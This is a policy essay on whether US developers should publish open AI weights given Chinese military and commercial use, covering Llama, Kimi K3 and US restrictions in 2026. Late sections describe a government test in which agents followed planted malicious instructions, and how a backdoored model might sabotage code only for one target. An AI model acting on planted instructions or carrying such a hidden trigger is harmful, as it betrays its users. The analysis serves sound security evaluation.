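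In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have since given examples of what the PLA wants, drawn from thousands of purchasing documents spanning three years. One unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate text, analyse flight paths and compare images. Others wanted help commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, training for cyberattacks and producing propaganda. These public requests can't show how many systems the PLA received or whether they worked.

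Some of these Chinese systems may be built on American open weights. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to do research with "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. DeepSeek built two models on Llama, including the 70-billion-weight model it released that January. If the laboratory meant that model, a published American model was still of some use to the PLA.

Chinese research into direct military use of Llama is well documented. No public evidence shows that a Llama-based system has given Chinese forces an advantage in operations, although a successful system would probably be kept secret.

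### A faster Chinese AI industry

There is better evidence that Llama helped China's AI companies. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese labs at first built their models on Llama and its architecture. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese labs had used Llama's design and training process to build their own models with similar performance.

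The most persuasive version of the appropriation argument is that this help could reach the military indirectly. McFaul and Bresnick find that commercial labs, not the government, develop China's most capable models, and that the PLA then acquires them. Critics can therefore argue that a search for Llama-powered weapons would miss Llama's main military effect, which may have been to help train the engineers and companies that now supply the PLA.

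The size of the effect is unknown. If Llama saved a Chinese company six months in 2023, the company might still be six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, or it might have reached the same point by now without Llama. Meta also described Llama's design in a public research paper, so Chinese labs could have copied the design without the weights.

China's industry also gets American help that does not depend on open weights. McFaul and Bresnick note that DeepSeek and others trained their models on American-designed chips and reportedly distilled American models. Distillation needs only a model's answers, which developers of closed models sell. An earlier study, CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, also treats chips as the main American contribution and warns that looser export controls would help the PLA.

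### Lost commercial advantage

American companies have lost ground to Chinese ones among users of open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on the hosting site Hugging Face. According to War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026), Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later.

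Publishing American weights may have contributed to this growth by giving Chinese companies an early start. But Luong attributes the growth to China's own strategy, in which most labs publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors. Users then improve the models, and the improvements attract more users. Keeping American weights private would not have stopped any of this, and would have left those users without an open American alternative.

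A company can also lose sales without its country becoming less safe. If a business in Brazil replaces an American model with a Chinese one, the American supplier loses revenue, but the Chinese military gains no new ability. The loss could affect security over time if it left American labs with less money for research or made other countries dependent on Chinese suppliers. Neither is an example of China taking an American model, and the second is more likely if American developers stop publishing their models.

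## How open-weights advocates answer the appropriation argument

Advocates of open weights have four main answers to the appropriation argument. They say that China would get the models even if developers kept them private, and that it gained little from Llama. They also say that open models strengthen America's own forces, and that the rest of the world would build on Chinese models if American companies stopped publishing weights. The second and third answers partly conflict, since a model too weak to help China's military would presumably do little for America's.

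### Zuckerberg's 2024 letter

Mark Zuckerberg gave the best-known version of the first answer on 23 July 2024, in his open letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Meta released Llama 3.1 the same day. According to Meta, the largest version, with 405 billion weights, was the first open model to match the best closed ones.

Part of Zuckerberg's letter is about business. TIME reported that he traced his support for open models to Meta's long struggle with Apple, which limits what Meta can build for the iPhone and takes a share of Meta's App Store revenue. He reasoned that if Llama became the industry standard, no competitor could put Meta in that position again. He also suggested that companies selling access to closed models had a financial reason to warn governments about open ones. Meta had its own interest, because bills then before Congress and the California legislature could have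 limited what it published.

Zuckerberg separated accidents from deliberate misuse. He expected open models to cause fewer accidents because more people can inspect and improve them. On deliberate misuse, he gave different answers for small attackers and hostile states. He argued that governments and large companies could keep small attackers in check because they would have similar models and much more computing power.

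He argued that China would get closed models anyway, because it is good at espionage and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it. If all models were closed, he argued, only a few big companies and America's adversaries would probably have leading AI, while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without. Closed development might also cause the United States to lose its lead.

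### Whether China could steal closed models

Zuckerberg wrote that models that fit on a thumb drive are easy to steal. At two bytes per weight, the largest Llama 3.1 takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a large thumb drive. But RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) treats the size of leading models as an advantage for defenders. If a company limits the data leaving its servers to 10 megabits a second, an intruder needs about seven and a half days to copy 810 gigabytes, and nearly eight weeks to copy a model with three trillion weights. A company can also let its staff use a model without letting them copy it, because few people need to read the whole file.

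RAND interviewed 32 experts and set out five levels of security. The first keeps out amateurs, and the fifth should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading companies are between the second and third levels, though none discloses its level. The first version of a detailed standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026. Zuckerberg was therefore probably right that a determined Chinese operation could succeed. The two leaks RAND cites, of a Mistral model and Meta's first Llama, are not known to have involved a foreign state.

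The risk of theft doesn't by itself justify publishing the weights. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg's solution to theft was "to just give it to them for free". An attempted theft may fail or take time, so keeping the weights private can still delay China. Suppose China would need 12 months to match an American model on its own, and has a 60% chance of stealing it after three months. Keeping the weights private then delays China by an average of 6.6 months (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 12), while publishing them reduces the delay to zero. Zuckerberg's argument fully holds only if theft is both quick and nearly certain.

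A stolen model would also reach fewer people than a published one. An intelligence service might share it with a few trusted laboratories, but published weights are available to every Chinese company and to terrorists. Even so, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage.

Distillation is better evidence that closing a model doesn't keep its abilities from China. In September 2026 three American security agencies said six Chinese AI companies had copied abilities from closed American models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). But the companies still had to train their own models, and developers can try to block the accounts used for distillation. Just Security, an online journal of security law and policy, notes that outsiders can't easily measure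 how much a company gains from a distillation campaign. A second RAND report adds that ideas about how to build models are harder to protect than weights, because they pass through conversations and documents.

Some of Zuckerberg's later statements lend some support to critics. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. His August 2026 essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, supports export controls on chips because they slow foreign laboratories, and calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". If two months are worth that much, publishing a model well ahead of China's gives away a valuable advantage, even if China would eventually have stolen or matched the model.

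### Whether larger institutions could stop small attackers

Zuckerberg's answer about small attackers is most convincing for computer security. A bank can run the same model as a criminal group on far more hardware, find the flaws in its own software first and fix them. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 letter from more than 200 companies and organisations, published by Microsoft (2026), similarly argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that closed models can themselves be breached. This defence works only if defenders get the model in time and can install the fixes.

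In biology, extra computing power can't make up for slow testing and manufacturing of treatments. Miotti objected that an attacker has to be lucky only once. If the authorities stop 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% over ten attempts and 63% over a hundred. A society can tolerate an occasional successful hack, but perhaps not an engineered pandemic.

Zuckerberg's 2026 essay relies less on everyone having equal models. He proposes that companies give the government versions of new models that are still in training, so it can start protecting critical systems before public release. On biology, he recommends controlling physical materials and approving treatments faster. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a major problem. He says policy should change if harmful cases begin to appear, but by then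 Meta could not take back any weights it had published.

Larger institutions may be able to police small attackers, as the 2024 letter argues, but that argument doesn't cover China, which is itself a large institution with a great deal of computing power. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian governments would probably use models like Llama to keep themselves in power. He also worried about poorer countries whose institutions are too weak to police attackers.

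### What China gained from Llama

After the ChatBIT report in November 2024, Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Pomfret and Pang that any PLA use of Meta's models was unauthorised and broke the company's rules. The rules did prohibit such use, but they had not prevented it. In a statement to Gizmodo, Meta called the alleged role of "a single, and outdated" American model irrelevant. It said China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States, and that Chinese companies were publishing their own models at least as fast as American companies were.

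Meta fairly described the Llama model behind ChatBIT as "outdated", and the model had brought only a small improvement over an old chatbot. But Chinese defence researchers had also used other Llama models, and Meta's statement didn't address the more serious possibility that Llama had helped China's AI industry as a whole.

The most disputed example of that is Yi-34B, a model from 01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee. 01.AI published it on 2 November 2023, less than four months after Llama 2. The Decoder reported that Yi-34B equalled or beat the largest Llama 2 model, which had twice as many weights, according to 01.AI's own results.

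Later that month, a user of the hosting site Hugging Face asked 01.AI to rename two of Yi's components so that software written for Llama would work with it. 01.AI had used Llama's design but changed the names, and admitted an "oversight", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. In February 2024 the New York Times described Yi as built on Meta's technology.

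EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, replied that the newspaper had misunderstood the request. 01.AI had adopted Llama's architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside the model, but had trained its own weights on its own English and Chinese data. Meta had assembled that architecture from published research, much of it by Google. In 2021, Chinese researchers had invented one part, a method for keeping track of word order.

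Copying a model's weights can save far more computation than copying its architecture. 01.AI used Llama's architecture for Yi-34B but trained the model's 34 billion weights from scratch on three trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10²³ operations (6 × 34 billion × 3 trillion), or roughly 18 days' work for a thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second. Starting from Llama's weights, as the ChatBIT team did, could have saved most of that work.

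Llama did save 01.AI some engineering. On the page for its Yi models, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, the company thanks the Llama community for reducing the effort of building a model and for tools that also work with Yi. Those tools existed because so many people were using Llama's published weights.

Yi therefore supports much of Meta's reply, since a Chinese company matched a leading American open model within months without using its weights. But nobody has measured Llama's total contribution, and the Yi case doesn't show that it was small. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) that insights about design and training can matter for longer than any particular set of weights, and that publishing weights necessarily reveals a model's architecture.

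### American military access to Llama

On 4 November 2024, three days after the ChatBIT report, Meta opened Llama to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) and named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta made similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

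Civilian agencies were already building tools on Llama 2, as Meta (2024) had told NTIA that March. But Llama's terms had forbidden military use by anyone. In practice, this restrained American contractors more than the PLA, because the contractors could expect legal trouble if they broke a licence. The exception removed a disadvantage that Meta's own rules had created. That made good sense once the weights were public, though it doesn't settle whether Meta should have published them.

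Most of Clegg's examples were routine. Oracle was using Llama to summarise maintenance documents so technicians could repair aircraft sooner, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses. Clegg gave no measurements of the benefit. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Meta was an investor in Scale AI, and described the announcement as largely an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one.

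CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* makes a fuller case, which it calls preliminary. Open models could let more companies compete for defence contracts, since a small supplier can adapt an existing model without paying to train its own. The Pentagon could run open models on its own secure computers, and developers could adapt them to specialised military tasks that large AI companies neglect.

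The most concrete benefit is in maintenance. A military AI system may need retraining as conditions change, and if only the original supplier has the weights, the Pentagon has to pay whatever that supplier asks. CSIS compares this with a US Army aircraft programme worth nearly $70 billion, in which the Army chose a company that would hand over the technical data needed for repairs, even though a rival had bid $3.6 billion less.

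However, the PLA can also use a published American model to repair aircraft. Withers told NTIA that public weights do not favour American security in particular, because foreign developers can use them just as freely. The Pentagon could also get many of the same benefits by buying a private copy of a model's weights with the right to let other contractors modify it. CSIS thinks developers of closed models are unlikely to agree to that, but the Pentagon has a large enough budget that it could make this a condition of some contracts. A private copy would not include the improvements that outside developers make to a public model.

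Advocates have a stronger case on this point today than in 2024, when America was ahead and Withers argued that countries with weaker models gain most from foreign ones. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so a comparable American release gives the PLA little it doesn't already have, while American forces get an open model whose origin they have more reason to trust.

### The influence argument

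The last answer concerns other countries' use of American models rather than China's. In March 2024 Meta argued against American restrictions because technologies from other countries might become the global norm. "It's not as if that vacuum is not going to be filled by others," Clegg said in an interview for Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024).

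Two Just Security articles that CNAS republished that year developed the point. The first, *Open Source AI* (2024), argued that whoever controls the open ecosystem will strongly influence the digital future, and that Western restrictions would help China spread AI that carried its authoritarian values.

The second, CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), responded directly to ChatBIT. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had called for a bill that could have stopped American companies from publishing weights, in order to "keep American AI out of China's hands". The article accepted that ChatBIT illustrated a real trade-off, but said policymakers should ask whether the world will rely on American AI or on increasingly capable Chinese models.

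Open technology can set standards. Clegg compared open models to Linux and Android. Once developers have written tools for a popular model, later developers have a reason to choose a compatible one. 01.AI, for example, came under pressure to use Llama's names in Yi so that the model would work with Llama's tools.

It is less clear how much power this gives a government. Llama's popularity didn't let Meta or Washington control what 01.AI did, and nobody can cut off a user who has already downloaded the weights. Influence would have to come through later versions, related cloud services and chips, or the content of a model's answers. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* notes that Chinese models follow state censorship, though American ones also avoid some political subjects. It lists open AI with trade, investment, alliances and cultural diplomacy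 as an instrument of national influence. It also warns that treating open AI as a contest for power could encourage a reckless race.

The record since 2024 only partly supports the prediction about withdrawal. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models passed Meta's Llama in total downloads in September 2025, around the time Meta was publishing few models. But Qwen had begun taking users from Llama a year earlier, while Meta was still publishing regularly. Restrictions on American releases can't explain that earlier shift, since the United States had not imposed any.

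Publishing an American model doesn't guarantee that people will use it. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among research papers using a single family of language models, 22.0% used Qwen, 1.9% used Google's open-weight Gemma and 0.7% used OpenAI's gpt-oss, though gpt-oss had been available only since August 2025. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) finds that African developers choose models for practical reasons of affordability, access and agency. That suggests they would adopt an American open model if it were good and cheap, but it doesn't suggest they would choose one because it was American.

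Some people who make the influence argument would profit from it. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future supports open-source AI, but he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems (*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026).

China may also choose to stop releasing open-weight models. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examines draft export controls, announced by Beijing in October 2026, that could limit the publication of Chinese weights. If Chinese companies pull back, American restrictions would no longer let them dominate open-weight models, but an American open model would face less competition for users.

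### The same adversary, opposite conclusions

The appropriation and influence arguments are both based on the premise that China is a rival the United States must stay ahead of, but they lead to opposite conclusions. Publishing a strong American model helps China as a user of American models but hurts it as a supplier to other countries. The appropriation argument is about the first effect and the influence argument is about the second, so each side has to show that its effect is larger.

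| | For the appropriation argument to be right | For the influence argument to be right |
|---|---|---|
| The American model | Is clearly better than anything China has | Is little better than China's, but good and cheap enough to attract users |
| Keeping its weights private | Delays China long enough to matter militarily | Delays China very little, because of theft, distillation or China's own progress |
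| Users in other countries | Would pay for closed American models instead | Would turn to Chinese open models instead |
| Widespread use of Chinese models | Gives Beijing little extra power | Gives Beijing lasting influence |

As a compromise while America keeps its lead, Withers suggested encouraging the spread of models that are level with China's or slightly ahead, and discouraging the spread of the most advanced ones. He thought this might also tempt Chinese developers to rely on American models and neglect their own. Many Chinese laboratories did start with Llama, but they soon built competitors to it.

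Meta's releases in October 2026 look much like this compromise. It kept its newer models closed and published Muse Spark Open, which it says rivals and sometimes outperforms similar Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*, 2026). China probably gains little from such a release. But a model only slightly ahead may not win back many users, particularly if Chinese companies charge less. An American open model that was far ahead would attract more users, but would also be worth more to the PLA.

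## The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

The appropriation argument assumes that the best open weights are American and that China wants them. Most of the best ones are now Chinese, so an American company that keeps its weights private withholds less from China than it would have in 2023. Many people worried about China have turned to a different danger, that Americans and their allies will come to rely on Chinese models. According to this dependence argument, such reliance gives China influence or a route for sabotage. The measures differ too, because Washington can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, but it can try to limit who uses the model or how the company builds the next one.

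### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

This change began with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. As Farrell (2026) recalls in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*, DeepSeek trained R1 on less powerful chips and at a fraction of the cost of some competing models, yet it beat models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several complex tests. Millions of Americans downloaded the company's free app. R1 cast doubt on the expectation that chip controls would keep China far behind.

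Governments reacted by restricting DeepSeek on their own devices. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes executive action in Texas, New York and Virginia within weeks, and bills in Georgia and Kansas that also covered other Chinese models. A major worry was privacy, because DeepSeek's servers are in China. This worry applies more to the app than to the weights, since people can run a downloaded copy without contacting DeepSeek.

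The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated open weights mainly as an opportunity. It turned the influence argument into policy, saying that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, and it called for leading American ones. The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models and said the government would help start-ups and academics get computing power. An executive order that month created a programme to offer allies packages of American infrastructure, tools and models, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

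The plan did not restrict Americans' use of Chinese models, and officials disagreed about whether to do so. Their disagreement became public a year later.

### Kimi K3 and the events of July 2026

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* notes that the model scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable models.

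On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived interest in restrictions that officials had considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect cut off American access to their models without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could publish an advisory that discouraged American companies from using Chinese models.
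- An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had blocked all four. Some of them had since left, and officials more worried about national security had gained influence. One of Axios's anonymous sources expected a slower campaign of procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models, rather than an outright ban.

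Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of theft. As Stan reported in *White House* (2026), Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had got access to banned Nvidia chips in Thailand and had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. If so, a Chinese company had copied abilities from a model whose weights Anthropic never published, and was about to make them available to everyone by releasing K3's weights.

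Kratsios also defended ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation, and objected only to covert, industrial-scale copying. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said such copying could lead to sanctions and Entity List designations. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), this distinction could let the administration punish particular Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights.

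British and American government testers published their joint evaluation of K3's hacking ability on 23 July. K3 did significantly worse than other leading models, so the test gave more support to concerns about its missing safeguards than to fears that China had caught up.

The industry letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" followed on 24 July. Microsoft organised it, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. Google and OpenAI, whose best models are closed, signed over the weekend. Anthropic was then the only leading American developer that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. On 27 July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a post denying that the company had ever advocated a ban on open weights.

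Moonshot released K3's weights the same day. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and computing platforms from Alibaba and Huawei had already adapted to it, as Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. Washington could still have barred K3 from American companies and data centres, but it could no longer have stopped anyone determined to get the weights.

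### What Washington has done since

The administration has not banned Chinese open-weight models. On 4 August it showed leading AI companies a framework for testing powerful models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report based on American media, explains that companies would voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open models could face review later if their abilities increased sharply.

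The framework expressly rules out using it to restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It was also poorly suited to dealing with Moonshot, because it depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, concluded that the administration seemed to fear a few closed American companies dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers as one of the things outsiders didn't know.

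Washington has been more willing to restrict what the government itself uses. In late July the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including other companies' software built on its models. The public learned of the order only in October. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the department's concerns included DeepSeek's servers in China, the risk that Chinese authorities could see American data, and flaws in its iPhone app. An agency running downloaded weights on its own computers would avoid all three problems, but the order also describes the models themselves as a threat. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of politicising technology and trade.

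*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress that would go further. The table lists them with the measures already in force.

| Measure | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act of December 2025 | DeepSeek models on Pentagon systems | Law |
| Homeland Security order | DeepSeek products, and software built on its models, in civilian agencies | In force |
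| Rule on overseas computing | Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal use of models from "foreign entities of concern", and software that relies on them | Introduced 1 October 2026 |
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Pentagon use of models from a list of Chinese companies, and models derived from them | Proposed |
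| Entity List designations over distillation | American dealings with the Chinese developers | Not adopted as of mid-October |

The Senate's clause on derived models would stop contractors from relabelling a Chinese model as their own. The clause may be hard to apply, because developers often combine models from several countries. DeepSeek's Llama-based models, for example, are partly American and partly Chinese.

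Government purchasing is also the easiest thing to restrict. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, observes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through such purchasing, and that a ban on downloads may not be lawful. Such a ban would also be hard to enforce outside large cloud companies.

The November rule on overseas computing affects future models. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres instead of importing them, and the rule requires licences for large rentals. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu's next flagship model was already late, partly because American companies had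 become better at blocking distillation.

A longer interval between releases would leave users of Chinese models further behind. Suppose each new Moonshot model is four months behind the best closed model when it comes out. With a release every six months, the gap grows to ten months before the next one arrives and averages seven. With a release every twelve months, it grows to sixteen months and averages ten. The effect could be smaller, since other Chinese companies may publish models in the meantime. Zhipu, for instance, built GLM-5.4 by improving an existing model of 750 billion weights. It released GLM-5.4 in November and says it performs as well as models three or four times the size.

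### The letter's case for open weights

The July letter's signatories wanted to prevent restrictions on open weights in general. They argue first that if many organisations can build on advanced models, companies have to compete over models, chips, cloud services and applications, and prices fall. A business can run a cheap specialised model for routine work and pay for a leading closed one only when a problem needs it.

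They also argue that open weights give customers control, since a customer with its own copy of a model keeps its data and isn't tied to one supplier. And they want people who defend computer systems to have models as capable as the attackers'.

They warn against leaving advanced AI with a few closed providers, whose models would become single points of failure. For example, the month before, in June 2026, Anthropic had disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the government placed export controls on them, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. The models stayed offline for nearly three weeks. A company running downloaded weights could have kept working.

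All of this is also true of Chinese weights, though the letter does not mention China. An American company can use Kimi K3 to get low prices, keep its data private and avoid depending on a single supplier. The letter therefore makes a better case for letting Americans use open models than for its claim about American leadership, which also requires competitive American open models. The signatories do propose help with computing power and shared training data, which could produce such models.

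In their letter, Microsoft and the other signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release, and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They respond by discussing cybersecurity, but do not mention biological weapons, the subject of the most serious argument against irreversible release.

The July letter doesn't answer the bioterrorism argument, which matters because its signatories want safeguards based on "real and demonstrated harms". That standard may be acceptable for software flaws, but the first demonstrated harm from an engineered virus could be an epidemic. The omission doesn't show that the signatories dismiss the danger, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI had signed the letter on DNA screening seven weeks earlier.

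### How use could become dependence

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, gives the most careful version of the dependence argument. Sharma accepts that espionage and dangerous capabilities are real risks, but thinks it matters more whose models other countries build on.

Chinese open-weight models have been compared to Chinese equipment in telephone networks. Chinese state banks lent poorer countries the money to buy equipment from Huawei and ZTE on terms that no ordinary company could match. American officials feared that China would use the equipment to spy or to shut networks down. Nobody has publicly confirmed that China has used a Huawei backdoor to spy, but the equipment proved very hard to remove. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to replace Chinese equipment in rural American networks. The approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished six years later.

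In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit to build a national network, without asking the country to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the government lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

Sharma argues that free weights serve the same purpose in AI that cheap equipment did before, and that Chinese companies earn their money from the products and services around them. Alibaba gives away Qwen to attract customers to its cloud service. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. In August 2025 DeepSeek published a model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had a later model running on the day of its release. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan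 Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan.

Each of these can make it more expensive to switch to another supplier. Suppose a ministry has built five tools on Qwen, and moving each one to an American model would cost $20,000. Switching would cost $100,000. If it has 300 tools a few years later, switching would cost $6 million, not counting the cost of retraining staff or replacing chips. The ministry still owns its old weights, but it needs the next version to keep up, and the supplier can charge for that version, change its terms or not publish it. Beijing has considered restricting the release of the weights of China's most advanced models.

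Sharma concedes that the dependence is shallow so far. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and the main regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately use both American and Chinese base models. The argument is a forecast that switching will become harder.

Llama's history is a reason for doubt, because being the most popular open model did not give Meta a lasting hold over Chinese developers or other users. China may do better because its companies can supply chips, cloud services, training and credit together, but much of its power would then come from those rather than from the weights. Restricting K3 in America would therefore do little to limit the power China gains from, for example, a data centre that Huawei builds in Africa.

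Closed American models can also create dependence, which is more immediate because the supplier can cut off access in a day. After Anthropic withdrew its models in June, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that Chinese models would be "an attractive back-up" for some uses, particularly when they were open. Sharma recommends that America offer good open models, with affordable computing and finance. Sharma writes that it now mostly sells closed models, which create the dependence other countries are trying to escape.

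### What a local copy protects against

Advocates of open weights reply that a user can run a Chinese model on local computers, inspect it and keep it forever. This reply addresses some worries much better than others.

| Worry | Using the developer's service | Running a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Possible with every request | Preventable by blocking outside connections |
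| Loss of access | Possible at any time | Impossible for the copy the user has |
| Poor resistance to manipulation | Depends on the developer | Still there, though the user can add protections |
| Deliberate sabotage | The developer could change the model unnoticed | The model stays fixed, but a hidden flaw may be hard to find |
| Needing the next version | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer |

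American government tests provide the best evidence on manipulation. In September 2025 CAISI reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. Such instructions could make an agent send out a password, for example. Blocking connections to China doesn't fix this, because the weakness is in the model and the attacker could be anyone. The test result doesn't mean that DeepSeek intended harm, since weak security training would have the same effect.

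Sabotage is harder to assess. Researchers can't read a model's trillions of weights like source code to work out everything it might do. They have to test its behaviour, and a saboteur would choose a trigger that testers were unlikely to try. For example, a model might write sound code for everyone except a particular defence contractor. In July, one of Axios's sources described a campaign to draw attention to "potential" backdoors in Chinese models, which is a weaker claim than saying that someone had found one.

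Even so, testing works better on a downloaded copy than on a service, because the copy doesn't change afterwards. Many independent groups can study the same file and publish any flaws they find. American researchers can do this only if they have access to the models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*).

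Many users also can't run the largest models themselves. Compressed to half a byte per weight, K3 would take up about 1.4 trillion bytes, which would fit in the memory of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. The Business Times reported a late-November price of $7.19 per chip per hour, so renting that server for a year would cost about $500,000. A bank or a ministry can afford this, but smaller users will probably rely on someone else to host the model. Their privacy then depends on whether the host is in China, not on who trained the weights.

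The case for keeping Chinese models out of sensitive government systems is much stronger than the case for a general ban. A defence agency has secrets worth stealing and can afford alternatives, while a shop that uses Qwen to write product descriptions would lose little if the model were sabotaged.

### Accusations of commercial motive

Each side accuses the other of arguing from self-interest. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, wrote in July that the leading closed developers wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios's anonymous sources said that leading AI companies or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models.

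Closed developers would gain from such a ban. TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that many businesses prefer cheaper Chinese models to more powerful ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. A ban would force some of those customers to come back. Anthropic denies wanting a ban, but the limits on chips and distillation that it supports would also slow its Chinese rivals.

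The letter's signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers, so they profit when more organisations run their own models. Together AI and Fireworks AI charge customers to use open models. Uber, DoorDash and Spotify buy AI and benefit from lower prices. Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, according to Zhou. Nvidia's interest in Chinese models is more mixed, since those that run well on Huawei's chips could reduce its sales.

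These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't establish which side is right, because a company can profit from a warning that is true. Dismissing arguments because of their motives would mean dismissing both of these, and a government would still have to decide what to do about K3.

OpenAI and Google both signed the letter, although cheap open models compete with what they sell and OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Statements against a company's interest deserve somewhat more weight, so these signatures make it harder to dismiss the letter as lobbying by companies that make money from open weights. But both companies also publish some open models and want developers' goodwill, so signing may have done them little harm.

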